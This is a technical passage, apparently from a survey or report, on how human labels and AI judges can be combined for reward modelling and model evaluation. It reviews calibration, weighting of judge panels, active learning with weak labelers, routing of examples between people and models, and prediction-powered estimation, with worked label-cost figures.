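Developers can also use seed labels to improve a prompted judge by choosing its instructions, correcting its scores, weighting it against other judges, or retraining it. The last three uses differ mainly in how many parameters developers must fit to the labels.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a classical result that makes this precise. Suppose a model has d adjustable numbers and some setting of them describes people's choices correctly. If the developer fits them to n human labels by maximum likelihood, the average loss on new choices exceeds the best achievable by about

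d / (2n),

where the loss is the one developers minimize when they fit a reward model. An excess of 0.01 is roughly what a model incurs if its predictions are six points off when the true probability is near 70%. Getting down to 0.01 takes 50 labels for every adjustable number.

| What the labels determine | Adjustable numbers | Labels for an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch and shift of one judge's scores | 2 | 100 |
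| Weights for seven judges, plus a constant | 8 | 400 |
| Scores for 20 chatbots | 19 | 950 |
| Last layer of a 7-billion-parameter reward model | 4,096 | 204,800 |

The formula holds only when there are many more labels than adjustable numbers, so the last row is not a forecast. Developers train useful reward models on far fewer labels, partly because the features already capture much of what matters and partly because training penalizes large weights. The first two rows are more dependable. According to them, correcting one judge or weighting a handful of judges takes hundreds of labels.

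Cai and colleagues applied the result to ranking chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer wants a score for each chatbot that predicts who wins. With 20 chatbots there are 19 scores to fit, because only the differences between scores matter. The developer can instead find the ranking the AI judges share and use human labels only to stretch or shrink the gaps between scores, which leaves one number to fit. If people share the judges' ranking, this second method needs one-nineteenth as many human labels.

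People won't share the judges' ranking exactly, so some loss Δ remains even after the best possible stretching. The excess loss is then about 19/(2n) for people alone and Δ + 1/(2n) for the judges' ranking. With Δ = 0.01, the two compare as follows.

| Human comparisons | People only | Judges' ranking, stretched to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
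| 3,200 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

The judges help below 900 comparisons and hurt above that. The developer doesn't know Δ in advance, so DIAL fits human and AI comparisons together and gives the AI comparisons an adjustable weight. It chooses the weight that best predicts each human comparison from all the others, so it needs no separate validation labels. An approximation avoids refitting the model for each prediction.

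The team tested this with 21 judges and 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. With fewer than 800 human comparisons, the human-only fit sometimes had no finite solution, which can happen when a chatbot wins every comparison in the sample, because no score is then high enough. The fits that used the judges already agreed well with held-out human rankings at those budgets. From 800 comparisons upward, using the judges helped only modestly. A simpler method, which ranks the chatbots by human comparisons and uses the judges to set their scores, improved on the human-only ranking by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings. That puts about two to five more of the 190 pairs of chatbots in the right order. DIAL's τ was within 0.013 of the simpler method's.

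The AI comparisons also cost money. The team collected more than 410,000 across three benchmarks, which would cost $41,000 at $0.10 each, while 800 expert comparisons would cost $8,000. With only 2,000 AI comparisons, the judges' ranking was less reliable. A method that kept that ranking fixed barely improved with more human labels, but the method with the adjustable weight did improve.

Some of a judge's errors can be corrected without any human labels. Many judges favor whichever answer comes first. DIAL models this bias with a constant b_k for each judge k, which raises the log-odds of the first answer and lowers those of the second. If the judge is shown some pairs in both orders, b_k can be estimated from its verdicts alone. Expert labels are better kept for errors that can be found only by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

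### Choosing a prompt or rubric

When a developer tests several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck, and the luck is larger when there are fewer labels. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true agreement rate of 85% and make independent mistakes. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 92% on 100 labels and about 88% on 400. The effect is smaller in practice because prompts for the same judge share many of their mistakes.

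*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* gives the standard guarantee for this kind of choice. If the developer picks the best of C candidates on n fresh labels, then with probability 1 − δ the error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the truly best one by at most

2√(ln(2C/δ) / (2n)).

Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. Adding candidate prompts has a much smaller effect. At δ = 0.05, going from 20 prompts to 200 raises the bound by only 16%. The bound is very conservative, though, and with 20 prompts and 100 labels it is 37 percentage points.

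The developer can save labels by asking people only about items on which the prompts disagree. Suppose two prompts give different verdicts on 10% of items, and the better one is right on 60% of those. Their agreement rates differ by two points, and detecting that difference in a random sample takes about 1,000 expert labels, or $10,000. But about 900 of those labels would go to items where both prompts give the same verdict, and these don't help the developer choose between them. Running both prompts on 1,000 items costs $200, and labeling the 100 disagreements costs $1,000. The developer then learns which prompt is better, but not its overall agreement rate, because the 100 items are not a random sample.

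A prompt can also matter less than it seems to. In the regime-map experiments, asking four judges for a single letter instead of a structured JSON reply changed about a third of their verdicts on LLMBar, which tests how well judges recognize whether an answer follows instructions. Yet after the researchers fitted the judges' combined output to human labels, the mean squared error differed by at most 0.008 between the two formats. The fitted correction seems to have offset most of the change, so a developer who plans to fit one anyway may have little reason to use many labels to choose a prompt's wording.

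### Correcting one judge's scores

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction called Bridge that works with any judge, including those available only through a paid interface. It starts from the probability the judge gives each verdict. If the judge answers immediately, the developer can read this from the model's output probabilities. If the judge reasons first, the developer estimates it by running the judge several times and counting the verdicts, which multiplies the price.

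For accept-or-reject verdicts, let z be the log-odds of the judge's probability of accepting. Bridge predicts that a person will accept with probability

1 / (1 + exp(α − (z − γᵀx)/β)).

Here β corrects for overconfidence, α shifts the cutoff, and x lists features of the answer, such as its length, that may affect the judge differently from people. The developer fits α, β and γ to human labels. If people agree with only 70% of the verdicts that the judge gives with 90% confidence, and α and γ are zero, β is about 2.6. The correction then lowers a stated 99% to 85%.

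With only α and β, the correction is a form of calibration and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Adding features can change the order. If the judge adds half a point of log-odds for every extra hundred words and people don't, the correction subtracts it, and a short answer can move above a long one. Each feature adds one more number to estimate. The paper also derives confidence intervals and significance tests for each of these numbers, so a developer can check whether a suspected bias is real before correcting it.

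The uncertainty in all these numbers shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. In the simplest case, where the judge gives every verdict with 90% confidence, fitting β amounts to measuring one agreement rate. If that rate is 70%, 20 labels estimate it to within about 20 percentage points, 80 labels to within 10, and 320 labels to within 5. Twenty labels are therefore enough to show that a judge is badly overconfident, but not to decide how far to trust it.

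Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on Chatbot Arena and on BigGen Bench, where people score single answers. Bridge brought the judges' probabilities closer to human ratings, even without features.

### Weighting several judges and splitting the labels

The regime-map study examined how best to combine the known verdicts of seven judges. One option is a weighted sum, which has about one number to fit per judge. Another is a table with a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. Seven judges that can each answer A, B or tie can produce 2,187 patterns, so a few hundred labels leave most of the table empty.

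The simpler methods had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them by a clear margin. The table did better when the researchers constructed data in which the right answer depended on combinations of six judges' verdicts that no weighted sum could capture. Its error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 1,024, when the labels covered every pattern of verdicts. The researchers found little sign of such combinations in the real data.

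The next table shows how the simpler methods improved with more labels. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted value and the human label. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25 on every dataset except SummEval, where people score summaries on a scale.

| Dataset | Fewest labels for fitting | Error | Most labels for fitting | Error | Other labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
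| RewardBench | 50 | 0.022 | 800 | 0.023 | 600 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.221 | 300 | 0.183 | 200 |
| SummEval | 32 | 0.051 | 800 | 0.044 | 384 |
| Arena100K | 50 | 0.237 | 400 | 0.232 | 400 |

On RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a clear winner, the judges' predictions were already very good with 50 labels, and adding 750 more did not improve them. On Arena100K, which contains votes from Chatbot Arena, the predictions stayed only slightly better than chance, probably because voters often disagree about which answer is better. Labels helped most on LLMBar, where the error was still falling at 300 labels.

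The last column is a reason for caution, because in every run the researchers also used fixed blocks of labels to rank the judges and to choose among the fitted candidates. The LLMBar result with 20 labels required 220 in total, so the table provides little information for developers who have only a few dozen.

For moderate budgets, the paper recommends splitting labels 1:2:1 between ranking the judges, fitting the combination and validating the choice. With 400 seed labels, that means 100, 200 and 100. Using 1:1:1, 1:3:1 or 1:1:2 instead made almost no difference, changing the error by at most 0.002 with totals of 500 to 1,400 labels. At the largest budgets, keeping all seven judges and fitting their weights did as well as choosing how many to keep, so a developer with a small pool of judges may be able to skip the ranking labels.

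*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) makes a much stronger case for keeping every judge. On RewardBench, a calibrated panel of 104 judges reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. On the harder RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five.

Results from a third test, JudgeBench, cast doubt on these findings. Calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9% but barely changed the order of the items (rank correlation 0.94). Rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the judges' scores mixed them together. Even a simple majority vote, right 70% of the time on JudgeBench, reached 100% after calibration. A likely explanation is that the correct answer had the same code in nearly every pair, so calibration could succeed by predicting that code regardless of the judges' scores. If so, the 75-label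 figure measures how many labels the method needed to learn the code, and is a poor basis for planning a budget.

In the theory in Li's paper, which doesn't depend on those experiments, an extra judge can't make an ideally calibrated prediction worse. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. But this assumes that the developer knows how every judge behaves. Without calibration, the best three judges on JudgeBench were right 80.3% of the time, and all 38 together were right only 73.9% of the time. The method for combining them assumed that their mistakes were independent, which is badly wrong for AI judges.

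### Why more judges don't replace people

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with human labelers on 1,000 items from each of three language tests. Each item had labels from 100 people, which is unusually many. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, labelers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, they choose which of two explanations better fits a story. The researchers measured how far the panel's votes were from the distribution of all the human answers, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

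| Judges in the panel | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Each entry is a number of people per item. The 32-judge figures are measured, and the others are calculated from the paper's formulas for an average panel drawn from the same pool. On a fourth test, of whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 judges was worth only 1.5 people.

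The reason is that the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance v and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the average of m judges has error variance

v × (1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ).

If judges' errors were independent, using 32 judges would cut the variance to 3% of a single judge's. On MNLI, the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) was about 0.42, so five judges leave 54% of the variance, 32 leave 44%, and adding more can't reduce it below 42%. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

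A panel can still be good value. At $0.10 per verdict, five judges cost $0.50 per item and did about as well on these tests as two or three people, who would cost $20 to $30 at the expert rate. But going from five judges to 32 on 10,000 items would cost another $27,000, more than the whole budget in the running example, and would remove only about a tenth of a single judge's variance. These numbers may not carry over exactly to chatbot answers, because people disagree about those in different ways than about whether one sentence contradicts another. But the regime-map results point the same way. With the largest label budgets, using a weighted panel of seven instead of the best single judge reduced error from 0.219 to 0.183 on LLMBar, but only from 0.234 to 0.232 on Arena100K and from 0.045 to 0.044 on SummEval.

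Replacing judges can help more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. On all four tests, some replacement raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate in the pool, and those they added ranked 15th or lower. Apparently, the strongest models' judgments had overlapped. But the researchers chose the new panels from hundreds or thousands of candidates using the same 1,000 items they scored them on, so some of the accuracy gain may be luck.

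A developer needs human labels to find such replacements, because agreement among the judges doesn't show whether they are right. If every judge in the pool favors long answers, they will agree more often than they should, and a developer without human labels could mistake that agreement for accuracy. A few hundred expert labels can reveal the shared preference, and a correction like Bridge can then subtract it from every later verdict.

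## Which training examples should go to people and which to an AI annotator?

When a developer corrects an AI judge's scores, the judge still labels every example. The developer can instead give people the examples the judge is likely to get wrong and leave the rest to the judge. But nobody knows which verdicts are wrong until a person has checked, so some human labels have to go toward finding out. Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out how many in their 2015 paper on weak and strong labelers. In their example, a physician labels medical images reliably but expensively, while a medical resident labels them cheaply but makes some mistakes, possibly on any kind of image. The goal is a classifier that matches the physician as closely as possible, and they count only the physician's labels in their theory.

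### Learning where two labelers differ

One way to divide the work is to collect both expert and cheap labels on some examples and train a second model, the difference classifier, to predict where they differ. The expert then labels the examples with a predicted difference, and the cheap labeler does the rest. Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that this plan can fail however many labels the developer buys. A false alarm wastes only one expert label, but a missed difference puts a wrong label in the training data, and the missed cases may well have something in common. Suppose 3% of answers cite invented sources, the AI judge accepts them, and the difference classifier doesn't recognize them. The judge then labels all of these answers, so the final model learns to accept them too.

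The algorithm therefore puts a hard limit on missed differences. Among the difference classifiers that stay within the limit, it picks the one that predicts a difference least often.

Meeting this limit takes many expert labels. For the final model to come within ε of the best achievable error, the missed differences can make up only about a fraction ε of all examples. Training a difference classifier to that accuracy takes roughly d′/ε examples with both labels, where d′ is the VC dimension of the class of difference classifiers. With d′ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 expert labels.

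Zhang and Chaudhuri reduce the number of labels needed by training the difference classifier on only some of the examples. Their main classifier uses disagreement-based learning, so it requests labels only where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. The difference classifier's mistakes elsewhere don't matter. If the disagreement region covers a share φ of the examples, the difference classifier can miss differences on a share ε/φ of the region, and training it takes about d′φ/ε labels. Once the region has shrunk to 10% of the examples, training takes 1,000 labels instead of 10,000.

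The algorithm works in rounds, and each round halves the target error:

1. It estimates φ, draws random examples from the disagreement region and gets both labels for each.
2. It trains a new difference classifier on them, subject to the limit on missed differences.
3. It draws a larger set of examples. Outside the region it infers the labels. Inside, the expert labels the examples with a predicted difference and the cheap labeler labels the others.
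4. It updates the main classifier with these labels, which shrinks the region for the next round.

### When the cheap labeler saves nothing

Zhang and Chaudhuri's first theorem guarantees, with high probability, a final classifier within ε of the best one. It requires only that some difference classifier in the class misses few enough differences. That is easy to satisfy, since a classifier that always predicts a difference misses none, but then the expert labels the whole region. Their second theorem gives the number of expert labels, up to constants and logarithms:

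A·d(ν²/ε² + 1) + θd′(ν/ε + 1).

As before, d is the VC dimension of the main class, ν is the error of its best classifier and θ is the disagreement coefficient. A is roughly θ computed over only the part of the disagreement region that goes to the expert. Without the cheap labeler, the first term would have θ in place of A and the second term would disappear.

The second term is the number of labels needed to train the difference classifiers. With d′ = d and ν = 0.25, it equals 23% of the number needed to learn without the cheap labeler when ε is 0.05, and 4% when ε is 0.01. If the main class contains a perfect classifier, both terms are of the same order, and the method saves labels only with a simpler class of difference classifiers. For linear classifiers on evenly spread data, the paper shows that the leading term can fall by a factor of up to √d, or ten for d = 100. These comparisons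 are more useful than the absolute numbers, because the paper's formula for the first step, with constants included, requires about a billion examples when φ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and d′ = 100.

In the worst case, A is as large as θ and the judge saves almost no expert labels. This can happen when the judge errs mainly on close calls. Early rounds include many easy examples, which the judge labels correctly. In later rounds only close calls remain, and the difference classifier predicts a difference on all of them, so the expert has to label them all. These rounds need by far the most labels, so the early savings hardly matter. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to ordinary active learning at that point.

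Random mistakes cause the same problem. If the judge is wrong on a random 15% of examples, no classifier can predict which ones, so the only way to catch nearly all of them is to send every example to the expert.

### Errors without a pattern

Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, do without the difference classifier. Their algorithm takes the cheap label on every example in the disagreement region and asks the expert about a random selection, with probability P. It then estimates each candidate classifier's loss on an example as

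cheap loss + (expert loss − cheap loss)/P

if the expert was asked, and as the cheap loss alone otherwise. The cheap loss is 1 if the candidate disagrees with the cheap label and 0 if it agrees, and the expert loss is defined in the same way.

Suppose P is 10%, and a candidate makes the same mistake as the judge. The estimate is 0 with 90% probability and 10 with 10% probability, so it averages 1, the true loss. If the judge is right, the two losses are equal and the estimate is exact whether or not the expert was asked. Only the judge's mistakes make the estimate noisy, so a better judge allows a lower P. Chen and colleagues show that P can fall to about the judge's error rate times the P needed without a judge. In the running example, that is about 15% of the expert labels needed without a judge, plus those needed to measure the judge's error rate.

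Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on the judge's error rate being similar across the disagreement region. The bound multiplies the highest error rate in the region by the ratio of the highest to the lowest. If the judge has a 15% chance of mislabeling every example, the bound is 15%. If the chance varies from 5% to 20%, the bound is 80%, which leaves little room to save expert labels. So this algorithm suits a judge whose errors are spread evenly, while Zhang and Chaudhuri's suits one whose errors are concentrated in a recognizable group of examples. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also measures the judge again in every round and stops using it when it performs too badly, so even a malicious labeler can increase the number of expert labels by at most a constant factor.

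They tested a simplified version on distorted images of handwritten digits, with cheap labels from networks trained on other kinds of distortion. The algorithm needed about 40% as many expert labels as random labeling did, and 56% as many as an active learner without cheap labels. When the cheap labels were very noisy, it did about as well as random labeling. The simplified version assumed equal error rates everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

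### Predicting the best mixture

Research on language models has mostly made little use of this theory. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, ask directly which mixture of human and AI labels produces the best reward model. They built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. Their router, HyPER, uses a model that predicts how well a reward model will perform after training on a given mixture.

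In *Hybrid preferences*, a summary for the research institute Ai2, Miranda (2024) describes how the team trained reward models on many mixtures of human and AI labels and scored them on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. For each mixture, the team counted how many of the comparisons labeled by people had each of several properties, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. They then fit a quadratic regression to predict the RewardBench score from these counts. To route a new dataset, the developer generates many candidate mixtures, predicts the score of each and picks the highest, without training on any of them.

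On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% of the human labels beat the fully human dataset. Across the experiments, the chosen mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench than labels from people alone or GPT-4 alone. The gain was only 2–3% when the reward models had to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks. A smaller gain is expected there because the router had optimized for RewardBench.

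Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. If so, sending people the hardest examples is a mistake. The result also depends on the annotators' expertise. The MultiPref labels came from crowdworkers, and specialists might do much better on complex prompts.

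The 37% figure leaves out the cost of building the router, which required human labels for all of MultiPref. At $10 each, 10,000 labels cost $100,000, five times the budget in the running example. HyPER can save money only on later datasets, and Miranda and colleagues report that it worked on preference datasets it had not seen. The comparison in *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system that routes product-labeling tasks for an online retailer, also assumes that the developer already has a labeled dataset, so it doesn't show that the router is worth using when every label must be bought.

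### Finding labels that don't fit

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for the AI annotator's mistakes without first collecting both human and AI labels. They have GPT-4o label every comparison and train a reward model on the results. They then compute a margin for each pair, which is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the rejected answer. A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern in the other labels, and a negative margin means it conflicts with them.

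The method reverses the labels with the most negative margins without human review, and people label the pairs with the next-lowest margins. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with clearly positive margins, leaving out the doubtful pairs in between. The new model's scores are used to rank the pairs again, and the cycle repeats, about five times in the main example. To save labels, the team ran this process on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

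On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with competing summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. These percentages amount to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels, or $97,000 and $65,000 at the expert rate.

Choosing the right pairs may not explain most of the gain. In one test on HH-RLHF that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds. Without the repetition and the filtering of doubtful pairs, it reached only 75.8%, even though people labeled as many pairs in each round. Xu and colleagues describe their random baseline only as AI labels combined with human labels on randomly chosen pairs. If that baseline had neither repetition nor filtering, the comparison is weak evidence of how much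 targeting helps.

A larger problem is that a model changed many of the "human" labels. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the revised labels as the human answers because annotators' mistakes tend to fall among the pairs that the method selects, and would spread through later rounds. But annotators would make those mistakes in real use too. The revision also makes the labels fit a pattern that a reward model can learn, which probably makes the high accuracies easier to reach.

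The table shows how often policies trained on each set of labels beat a model trained only to imitate good answers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, revised | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The revised labels did better than the originals, so the reversals seem to have removed more errors than they added. But the experiment tested RLTHF only with unusually consistent annotators, so how well it would work with ordinary ones is still unknown.

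### Escalating when the judge is unsure

A simpler approach lets the judge keep the examples it is confident about and passes on the rest. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. They start with a very high threshold and lower it in steps, each time counting disagreements with human labels and computing an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. They stop before the bound exceeds the limit. For a target of 90% agreement, with a 10% chance of missing it, a threshold that accepts 200 labeled comparisons passes with at most 14 disagreements, or 7%. Most of their experiments used 500 human labels to set the threshold.

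The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves fewer verdicts above the threshold. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, and asking the model to state its confidence was no better. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the results, which reduced the gap to under 10 points.

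The system tried cheap models first, moved to stronger ones when confidence was low, and gave no verdict if no model's confidence was high enough. With a target of 85% on Chatbot Arena comparisons, it judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. For 10,000 such pairs, having experts label the unjudged 37% would cost about $36,800. The confidence threshold still worked when the team set it on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another.

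The unjudged pairs are also harder for people. In a test with a 90% target, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90% on the others. A single human label is therefore less reliable on the pairs where this method would use one.

In *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a fast model labels the examples with low uncertainty, a reasoning model labels those in the middle range and people label the rest. The method picks the cheapest pair of uncertainty thresholds that keeps an upper bound on the overall error below a chosen limit. On a set of 500 math problems, it cost 79% less than having experts label everything and kept the error below 5%. Math problems have definite answers, so people disagree far less about them than about chat responses.

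Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested sending the pairs a reward model was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to judge. They measured uncertainty with the same kind of information matrix as in optimal design, so uncertainty is high for pairs unlike the training data and doesn't rise just because two answers are equally good. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when R1 judged 42.5% of the pairs in RewardBench and 44.1% of those in RM-Bench, a harder test.

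| Test | No pairs to R1 | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.4 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| RM-Bench | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 |

Overall, choosing uncertain pairs captured 86% of the possible improvement on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench, compared with 36% and 45% for random pairs. The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. With R1 judging about 18% of the pairs during training, the win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard was 29.8% with uncertain pairs and 28.5% with random ones. The paper suggests sending uncertain pairs to people as well, but replacing the 21,363 R1 calls in that training run with expert labels would cost more than $200,000.

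### When the AI is confidently wrong

With any of these thresholds, no person sees the examples where the AI is confident but wrong. In Jung and colleagues' 85% test, 14% of the accepted verdicts disagreed with people, which is 9% of all the pairs. GPT-4 judging every pair would have disagreed on 21.5%. So even if experts labeled every escalated pair correctly, reviewing that 37% of the data would remove about 58% of the errors and leave about 42% unseen. A random review of the same size would remove 37%.

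The benefit of sending uncertain pairs to R1 varies with the kind of error. On RewardBench's safety questions, sending random pairs gave higher accuracy than sending uncertain ones, as expected if the reward model made most of its safety errors with high confidence. But sending random pairs also beat sending every pair, so luck played a part, and on RM-Bench's safety questions uncertain pairs did better than random ones. RM-Bench's hard pairs are a better test because their style is meant to mislead the reward model, which scores below chance on them. Sending uncertain pairs still beat sending random ones there by six points, which is encouraging, but accuracy remained almost 14 points below R1's.

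RLTHF can catch a confident mistake by GPT-4o if it conflicts with the other labels, because the method doesn't rely on GPT-4o's confidence. But if GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too. The labels that then look wrong are those where GPT-4o correctly chose the shorter answer. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues do ask people to check pairs with high margins, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data and is only meant to detect low overall agreement. A bias that affects 5% of these pairs would probably go unnoticed.

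*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses expert labels on a random sample to account for confident errors when setting the threshold. Its guarantee covers the whole dataset, but meeting it can be very expensive. Suppose a judge labels 9,400 of 10,000 answers correctly with 70% confidence, and the other 600 incorrectly with 98% confidence. The developer will accept errors on 5% of the answers. The experts start with the answers the judge is least certain about, so they label all 9,400 correctly labeled answers first, and the error rate is still 6%. They then have to label the other 600 too, which brings the total cost to $100,000. Labeling only those 600 would have cost $6,000.

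To avoid this, Candès and colleagues adjust the uncertainty separately for different groups of examples. If the 600 answers all cite sources, a random sample of 200 labels will include about 12 of them, all wrong. The adjustment raises the uncertainty for the whole group, so the experts label it first. The developer needs a way to separate these answers from the rest, using either known features or clusters in the data.

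Other models can sometimes expose confident errors without any human labels. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model predict people's preferences and used three other models to estimate where it was wrong. If the small model gives one answer a probability p of being preferred, and the others give it μ on average, the priority for a human label is

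μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

This is the small model's expected squared error if the others are right. When the small model's probability p is 50%, the priority is 0.25 whatever the others predict. When p is 95% and the others put the probability at 20%, the priority is 0.72, so a person sees this confident but probably wrong prediction well before a 50% one.

Ding and colleagues also give extra weight to people whose preferences the small model predicts badly. In one setting, a person who scores 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the weight of a person who scores 0.9, where 1 means that all of someone's training labels are correct. Policies trained only on AI labels predict preferences less well than policies trained only on correct labels. With human labels on 20% of the comparisons, this setting closed 75–86% of that gap. It also did better than random selection and selection by the small model's uncertainty.

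The preferences in these policy experiments were synthetic, so other models may predict them more easily than real ones. A developer with access to three better models could have them do the labeling, but the comparisons described here don't include that option. The method can't find mistakes that all the models share. If the other models are also 95% sure of the wrong answer, the example's priority falls to 0.05, and a person is unlikely to see it except in a random check.

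## How many human labels can an AI judge replace when measuring a model?

In measurement, unlike in training, a developer can subtract an AI judge's average error without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for this called prediction-powered inference in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. Most of this work assumes the developer picks the items for people to label without looking at earlier results.

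### Subtracting the judge's average error

Let s be the human label on an answer, 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not, and let v be the judge's verdict on the same scale. People label n randomly chosen answers, which the judge also assesses. The judge alone assesses another N. The estimated share of acceptable answers is

(average of v over the N answers) + (average of s − v over the n answers).

In the running example, 80% of the assistant's answers are acceptable, but the judge passes only 71%. In the labeled sample, people accept about nine percentage points more answers than the judge does, and adding that difference to 71% gives about 80%.

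The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is. The first average has expected value E[v] and the second has expected value E[s] − E[v], so their sum has expected value E[s]. This requires only that the labeled answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest.

The two averages come from separate answers, so their variances add:

Var(v)/N + Var(s − v)/n.

More judge verdicts shrink the first term, but only more human labels shrink the second term. An average of n human labels alone has variance Var(s)/n, so the judge can help only if the gap s − v has a smaller variance than the label s.

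The gap between the human label and the judge's label sometimes varies more than the human label itself. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable and the judge is right on 85% of both good and bad ones. The gap is 1 for 13.5% of answers, −1 for 1.5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.136, compared with 0.09 for the human label. A developer who uses the gap to correct the judge would need 51% more human labels for the same precision than one who ignored the judge.

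### Giving the verdicts the right weight

A weight λ on the verdicts solves this problem:

(average of s over the n answers) + λ × (average of v over the N − average of v over the n).

If the judge passes more answers in the labeled sample than elsewhere, the sample was probably better than average, and the second term lowers the estimate. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of v have the same expected value. The variance is

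[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, v) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(v)] / n,

which is smallest at

λ* = Cov(s, v) / [(1 + n/N) Var(v)].

Substituting this weight gives

(Var(s)/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. This is never larger than the variance from human labels alone. With unlimited verdicts, n/N goes to zero and the variance is 1 − ρ² times the human-only variance. The sample efficiency factor, or how many times more labels the developer would need without the judge, is therefore

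1 / (1 − ρ²).

The judge replaces a share ρ² of the human labels. The table applies this to the running example's judge, which is right on 85% of good answers and 85% of bad answers. The last two columns show how many human labels, combined with unlimited verdicts, give the same precision as 2,000 human labels alone.

| Acceptable answers | ρ² | Factor | Labels needed, λ = 1 | Labels needed, best λ |
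|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 1.96 | 1,200 | 1,020 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1,394 | 1,107 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 1.61 | 1,774 | 1,238 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 1.35 | 3,013 | 1,486 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 1.18 | 5,548 | 1,691 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but it saves 45% of the labels when 70% of answers are acceptable and only about a quarter when 90% are. It saves fewer at 90% because its rejections predict human judgments less well. Only about four in ten of the answers it rejects are bad, compared with about seven in ten at 70%.

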